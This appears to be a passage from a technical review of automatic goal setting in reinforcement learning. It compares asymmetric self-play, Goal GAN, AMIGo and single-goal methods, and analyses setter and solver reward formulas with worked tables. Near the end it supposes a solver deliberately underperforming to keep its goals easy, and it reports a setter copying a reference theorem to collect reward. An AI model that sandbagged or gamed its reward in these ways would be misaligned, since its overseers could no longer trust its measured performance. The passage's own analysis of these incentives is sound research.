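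A sudden jump in the solver's ability could also disrupt these methods. If the solver masters every goal in a batch at once, Goal GAN labels them all as unsuitable, so the discriminator learns only which goals the generator should avoid. In reverse curriculum generation, a batch with no starts in the intermediate-difficulty band would leave no states from which to search for new ones.

The random noise in Goal GAN's goals, which has a standard deviation of 1 metre, gives some protection against getting stuck. In the example where the boundary moved 0.9 metres beyond the setter's usual stopping point, outward noise of this size would put about 18 per cent of goals past the new boundary, compared with about 3 in a million of the setter's walks. A generator can add this much noise because it only has to output a distant point, whereas an acting setter has to learn how to get there. Some of the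 generator's points will be inside walls, however.

Goal GAN beat self-play on Florensa and colleagues' Ant tasks, but the two methods differ in how they set goals as well as in how they judge them. Goal GAN's advantage may come largely from naming goals and adding noise to them, and less from the intermediate-difficulty band.

### Doing without a setter

Goal setters get stuck easily, and they may not be needed when people want the robot to reach one known goal. *A Single Goal is All You Need* makes the best case for doing without them. Its agent attempts the same hard goal in every episode. One network represents the current state and action, another represents a possible future state, and the product of the two representations estimates how likely the action is to lead to that future state. The policy learns to choose actions that this estimate rates as likely to lead to the goal.

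The four tasks were putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins, inserting a peg, and navigating a spiral maze. A random policy never solved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes each, or the maze in 400,000. The single-goal agent first succeeded after these numbers of attempts, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Lid on box | 3,197 |
| Block in bin | 9,329 |
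| Spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Peg in hole | 15,895 |

It also did considerably better than the same algorithm practising on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people, which suggests that a curriculum may not be essential. However, the comparison included only one automatic goal-setting method, which proposes subgoals halfway to the target, and left out Goal GAN, CuSP and asymmetric self-play.

The agent still learns about many goals, because its training later treats states it has visited as goals. Performance dropped when the researchers trained the policy only on the target, and also when they replaced the two representations with a single network that took in the state, action and goal. Other algorithms rarely reached the target when they practised on it alone, even with a dense reward. So the result depends on a particular way of learning and doesn't show that goal setters are unnecessary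 in general.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) give part of the explanation that the original paper lacked in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They show that the agent in effect maximises a reward produced by its own representations. As the representations change, this reward encourages the agent to explore until it finds the goal, and then to keep returning there. The effect comes from describing the states with a small number of independent features and doesn't require a neural network. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also studies exploration without external rewards.

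When given an impossible goal in a maze, this agent also got stuck on the way to it and left much of the maze unexplored. A solver that has to reach any point on request still needs varied goals, whether or not they come from a learned setter.

### An experiment that would settle it

Florensa et al. and Sukhbaatar et al. disagree about whether real solvers improve too quickly for their setters to follow. Researchers could test this by training the same setter and solver several times in one maze, changing only how often the solver updates its policy. After each update, they would measure how much the solver's reach had grown, how widely the setter's goals were spread, and how many of the setter's attempts still earned a reward.

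If this criticism is right, setters should get stuck soon after large jumps, and slowing the solver down should prevent it. If setters get stuck just as often with a slow solver, something else is the cause. Repeating the runs with Gaussian and discrete actions, and with one starting point and many, would show how much of the problem comes from the preference for a single direction.

The comparison should also include a setter that moves at random, a generator that outputs goals in the intermediate-difficulty band, and the single-goal method, all with the same solver where possible. It should count every step taken by either policy and test the solver both on one distant goal and on goals throughout the maze.

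## Which rewards oppose setter and solver, and which align them

Researchers call goal-setting games competitive, adversarial, cooperative or zero-sum, and the term for the same game sometimes varies between papers. Comparing the reward formulas resolves much of the disagreement. The calculations below apply the published formulas to simple examples and are not results from the papers.

### One goal and an improving solver

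To tell whether a reward opposes or aligns the setter and solver, we have to hold the goal fixed while the solver improves. During real training the setter keeps changing its goals, so its reward can stay level or rise while the solver gets better.

Take a goal that the setter reaches in 10 steps of an 80-step episode. At first the solver never reaches it. Then it succeeds on half its attempts, then on all of them, taking 30 steps each time, and finally it gets there in 10 steps. Suppose also that the threshold for a slow success is 20 steps, that a second solver always reaches the goal, and that regret counts a success as 1. The setter then earns on average:

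| Setter's reward | Solver never succeeds | Half the time, in 30 steps | Always, in 30 steps | Always, in 10 steps | Relation to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-difference (γ = 0.1) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | opposed |
| Failure (OpenAI's amounts) | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | opposed |
| Two-solver regret | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | opposed |
| Slow success | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | aligned, then opposed |
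| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | aligned, then opposed |
| Intermediate band (a label) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | aligned, then opposed |

The scales differ, so the numbers are only comparable along each row.

The time-difference reward opposes the solver most, because it falls whenever the solver succeeds more often or gets faster, whereas the failure reward stops falling once the solver always succeeds.

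Learnability and slow-success rewards start to oppose the solver at different points. The learnability reward, p(1 − p), has slope 1 − 2p, so it falls once the solver's success rate p passes 0.5. The slow-success reward keeps rising until the solver always succeeds, and drops only when the solver beats the threshold.

AMIGo's run on ObstructedMaze-1Q shows a similar pattern, with the setter's reward dropping each time the solver caught up. Campero and colleagues divide the run into five phases and call the fourth "completely adversarial", though both sides gained in the first. The goals changed throughout, so the run doesn't test a fixed goal, but the rewards moved as the table would suggest.

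Goal GAN's generator has a training target, but it loses no reward when the solver masters a goal. Rutherford and colleagues' learnability method has no learned setter. For these methods, "aligned" and "opposed" in the intermediate-band row therefore describe how the selection of goals changes rather than a setter's gain or loss of reward.

The regret row depends on the second solver staying fixed. A setter rewarded for the gap between two solvers gains when its favoured solver improves, so its reward is aligned with that solver and opposed to the other. In training, both usually improve. If their success rates stay equal and the favoured solver's score is the better of two attempts, regret behaves just like learnability, so the setter gains as both improve until they succeed half the time.

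### Adding up the rewards

As long as the solver is no faster than the setter, the total paid in the time-difference game is

R_A + R_B = γ(t_B − t_A) − γt_B = −γt_A.

Each extra step the solver takes lowers its reward by γ and raises the setter's by γ, so the two are in a zero-sum contest over the solver's time. Each step the setter takes lowers its own reward by γ without changing the solver's. In the example above, the setter's rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0 go with solver rewards of −7, −5, −3 and −1, and every pair adds up to −1, the penalty for the setter's 10 steps.

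When the solver is faster, the setter's reward is zero, as Florensa and colleagues point out, and the total is −γt_B. One formula covers both cases:

R_A + R_B = −γ·min(t_A, t_B).

The game is closer to zero-sum than this total suggests. If the solver also received a bonus of γt_A, the two rewards would add up to zero whenever the solver was no faster than the setter. The bonus wouldn't change the solver's best policy, because the setter's turn ends before the solver's begins. The floor at zero on the setter's reward, rather than the setter's penalty for its own time, therefore keeps the game from being equivalent to a zero-sum one. Because of the floor, a solver that is already faster than the setter can gain by speeding up further without reducing the setter's reward.

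For the robot arm of Plappert and colleagues, the totals for one goal are as follows, leaving out the solver's rewards for individual objects:

| Setter's goal | Total if the solver fails | Total if the solver succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, in the zone | 6 + 0 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Valid, out of zone | 3 + 0 = 3 | −2 + 5 = 3 |

Once the setter has chosen a goal, the solver's result only determines which agent gets five of the points. The game is therefore constant-sum for a given kind of goal, although the setter can lower the total by leaving the zone.

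The per-object rewards add a small general-sum part. With two blocks, they bring the setter and solver's combined reward to 8 if the solver succeeds and to 6 or 7 if it fails. The solver receives all of this extra reward, so it gives the setter no incentive to help the solver succeed.

The more recent *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) starts with an exactly zero-sum reward, in which the setter chooses from a list of tasks and receives minus the solver's return. It then adds a bonus of λH, where H is the entropy of the setter's choices and λ is the bonus's weight. The setter's and solver's rewards now sum to λH, which depends only on how widely the setter spreads its choices.

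Without the bonus, the setter does best by always choosing the task with the lowest return. The bonus changes the best policy to one that chooses each task with probability proportional to e^(−R/λ), where R is the solver's average return on that task. For three tasks with returns of 0, 0.5 and 1, and λ = 0.5, the setter would choose them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. A setter opposed to the solver can therefore still give it some easy tasks. The paper presents the bonus as a way to focus the solver on a manageable subset of tasks, which is odd because the bonus spreads out the setter's choices.

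In a navigation benchmark, this solver learned faster than solvers trained with competing methods, and its success rates on easy and hard tasks rose at a similar pace. The researchers also report that the setter went back to basic tasks when progress stalled. So an opposed reward can produce a useful curriculum. But the setter could only choose tasks from a list, and the solver had practised all of them before the setter took over.

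### What a pair would choose if it shared the total

If the setter and solver both received the sum of their rewards, most of these games would lead to trivial goals.

Under the time-difference reward, the setter's and solver's rewards never add up to more than zero. They total zero if the setter stops immediately and leaves the solver already at the goal, so the pair would maximize their combined reward by not moving.

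Having the setter and solver maximize their total reward would fail. With two blocks, a success brings a total of 8 and a failure at most 7, so the pair would choose the easiest valid goal, such as pushing one block slightly more than 4 centimetres.

Suppose the setter earns the learnability reward p(1 − p), where p is the solver's probability of success, and the solver earns 1 for a success. Their average total is then p + p(1 − p) = 2p − p². This rises until p = 1, so a pair maximizing the total would choose goals the solver has already mastered.

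CuSP, the method from *It Takes Four to Tango*, uses two-solver regret to reward its two setters, whose rewards for any goal add up to zero. The total reward for all four players is therefore the sum of the two solvers' returns, which is highest for goals that both solvers reach easily.

**Slow success:** here the answer depends on whether the pair shares the reward for one goal or for a whole episode. With a threshold of 20 steps and a maximum of 200, the totals for the first goal of an episode are:

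| Solver's result | Setter | Solver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrives | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Arrives in 10 steps | −0.3 | 0.955 | 0.655 |
| Arrives in 20 steps | 0.7 | 0.91 | 1.61 |
| Arrives in 40 steps | 0.7 | 0.82 | 1.52 |

For a single goal, the pair would therefore aim for the solver to arrive right at the threshold. This is the only sum here that favours a goal requiring some effort.

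But AMIGo's setter names a new tile after every success, so many short goals can yield more total reward than a few long ones. Suppose the solver's time penalty counts from the start of the episode. With ten goals of 20 steps each, the setter would earn 7 and the solver about 5, for a total of 12. With a hundred goals of 2 steps each, the setter would lose 30 but the solver would earn about 55, for a total of 25. If the two shared the reward for the whole episode, they would choose neighbouring tiles.

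### Why separate rewards prevent this

In training, each policy learns from its own reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' pseudocode updates the setter's parameters with R_A and the solver's with R_B. If the setter stops immediately, both rewards are zero. If it walks 10 steps to a goal the solver misses, the setter gets 6 and the solver gets −7. The total reward falls from 0 to −1, but the setter's update doesn't include the solver's reward, so the setter learns to walk rather than stop immediately.

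Training one network on the sum would also distort the solver's incentives. While the solver is slower than the setter, the total is −γt_A whatever the solver does, so cutting its time from 70 steps to 10 would not change it. Changing the weights doesn't help. If the setter's reward counted double, the total would be γ(t_B − 2t_A), and the solver would be rewarded for taking longer. If the setter's reward counted for half, the solver would again have a reason to hurry, but the total would still be highest if the setter stopped immediately.

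Keeping the rewards separate is most important, and it is possible even with a single network. In *Survive or Collapse*, one language model writes and answers questions using two different prompts, and each kind of output has its own reward. But sharing a network has side effects. In one version of *CompassPlay* (2026), which also studies language models that write and solve tasks, only the solver's answers earned rewards, yet the proposed tasks still changed during training because the same weights produced them.

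Separate rewards remove only the direct incentive to cooperate on easy goals. A solver that could foresee the setter's future updates might still gain by deliberately performing badly. Suppose it takes 15 steps over every 5-step goal. It loses 1.5 each time, while the setter earns 1 and so has a reason to keep setting such goals. If the solver mastered them, the setter might move on to 30-step goals, where the solver would lose 3 even if it matched the setter's speed. But a standard policy-gradient update doesn't account for how the setter will change. It compares the solver's attempts under the current setter, and a faster attempt at any given goal earns more.

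*CompassPlay* shows that a setter can choose trivial tasks even without sharing the solver's reward. Its setter earns more when training on a proposed task would move the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on a set of reference tasks, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The setter gets this reward only for tasks that the solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Among those tasks, the reward doesn't directly depend on the success rate, so it is aligned with what the solver could learn rather than how well it already does.

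In the theorem-proving experiments, the setter could see the theorem whose proof served as the reference. By the 75th round of training, 96 per cent of the eligible tasks were near copies of that theorem. With a reward for difficulty, fewer than 1 per cent were copies by the 40th round. Multiplying the new reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

In the coding experiments, the setter had no access to the reference problems. The model's average accuracy on three coding tests was 58.4 per cent with the new reward, 56.9 per cent with the difficulty reward, and 55.0 per cent in a single run with no setter reward. On mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than no setter reward (47.7 against 48.0 per cent), while the new reward reached 50.4 per cent. So rewarding the setter for the solver's learning can work better than rewarding it for difficulty, provided something stops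 the setter from repeating material the solver has already learned.

### Opposed rewards and shared demonstrations

A setter whose reward opposes the solver's can still be a good teacher. OpenAI's setter earns five extra points when the solver fails, yet the solver learned none of the test tasks without the setter's demonstrations. Jansonnie and colleagues call this setup an "adversarial reward structure" but note that the solver has something to learn from even when it fails.

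The setter can't withhold its demonstrations, because the training program records them. Once the solver has learned to copy a solution, the setter's reward for that goal falls from 6 to 1. The solver's weights don't change until the episode is over, so this later loss doesn't affect the reward for the demonstration and gives the setter no incentive to make its demonstrations hard to copy. A setter that planned across training updates would have a reason to do so, for example by adding pointless movements.

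But the failure reward doesn't encourage good demonstrations either. The setter's turn has a fixed length, and the setter earns the same whether it moves a block directly or by a roundabout route. If the setter could stop early, a time-difference reward would favour direct routes, so it might produce demonstrations more worth copying.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that, although the setter's and solver's rewards conflict over the solver's time, both policies benefit from more control over the environment. A setter or solver that moves the robot well can reach a given goal in fewer steps and so earns more. In their original method, the two networks have separate weights, so the setter's skill doesn't pass directly to the solver, as it does with cloning.

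### What the papers call these games

Campero and colleagues describe AMIGo as "constructively adversarial", and the slow-success row of the table supports this description. The environment's reward, which the setter and solver share, aligns them at every level of ability.

*It Takes Four to Tango* calls asymmetric self-play a "minimax game" in its introduction and a non-zero-sum game in its background section. In a minimax game, one player tries to minimise exactly what the other tries to maximise. The paper defines the solver's return as a discounted sum over time steps, so the solver earns more for arriving early, while the setter's reward depends only on whether the solver ends up at the goal. The sum of their rewards therefore varies, so "non-zero-sum" is the right description. "Minimax" would be right if the solver earned 1 for success and 0 for failure and the setter earned the reverse.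 It also fits the version in the main experiments, which is zero-sum because the setter received the negative of the solver's reward.

The same paper also describes Goal GAN as minimax. The term is reasonable for the contest between its generator and discriminator, but it is not very informative about the relationship between the generator and the solver.

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* correctly describes its own game as zero-sum before the entropy bonus is added. But it wrongly lists the work of Sukhbaatar and colleagues among methods that require perfect symmetry between agents. In that work, the setter and solver have different roles, inputs and rewards.

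Zhao and colleagues' RoboACE uses "adversarial" more loosely, because the system has no trained setter policy whose reward rises when the robot fails. The language-model agents that choose the tasks aim to increase the difficulty, but they also keep familiar tasks, to catch lost skills, and tasks that teach prerequisites.

### Filtering tasks and rewarding the setter

Research on language models in 2026 suggests that the choice of reward may matter less than which tasks the solver trains on. In *Survive or Collapse*, a model wrote short Python programs and predicted their output, and a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent under all three combinations of rewards tested. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under all four. The filter can therefore be studied separately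 from the rewards, but the experiments don't compare opposed with aligned rewards, because the setter's reward was always the solver's failure rate, differing only in which answer counted as correct. The result applies only in part to robots. The worst failures came from programs with ambiguous outputs and from solvers rewarded for agreeing with themselves, whereas a simulator can measure whether a block has reached its target. A closer match is a second experiment, which used a simple artificial language in which every program has exactly one output. Solvers rewarded for correct answers improved with the filter and stayed near their starting accuracy without it. Robot experiments have tended to change the filter and the setter's reward together. When OpenAI's setter produces an invalid goal, the program withholds the goal from the solver and gives the setter no reward, and *Explorer-Zero*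 (2026) treats invalid tasks for language-model agents in the same way. To separate the two effects on a robot, researchers would have to change the validity check while leaving the setter's reward alone.
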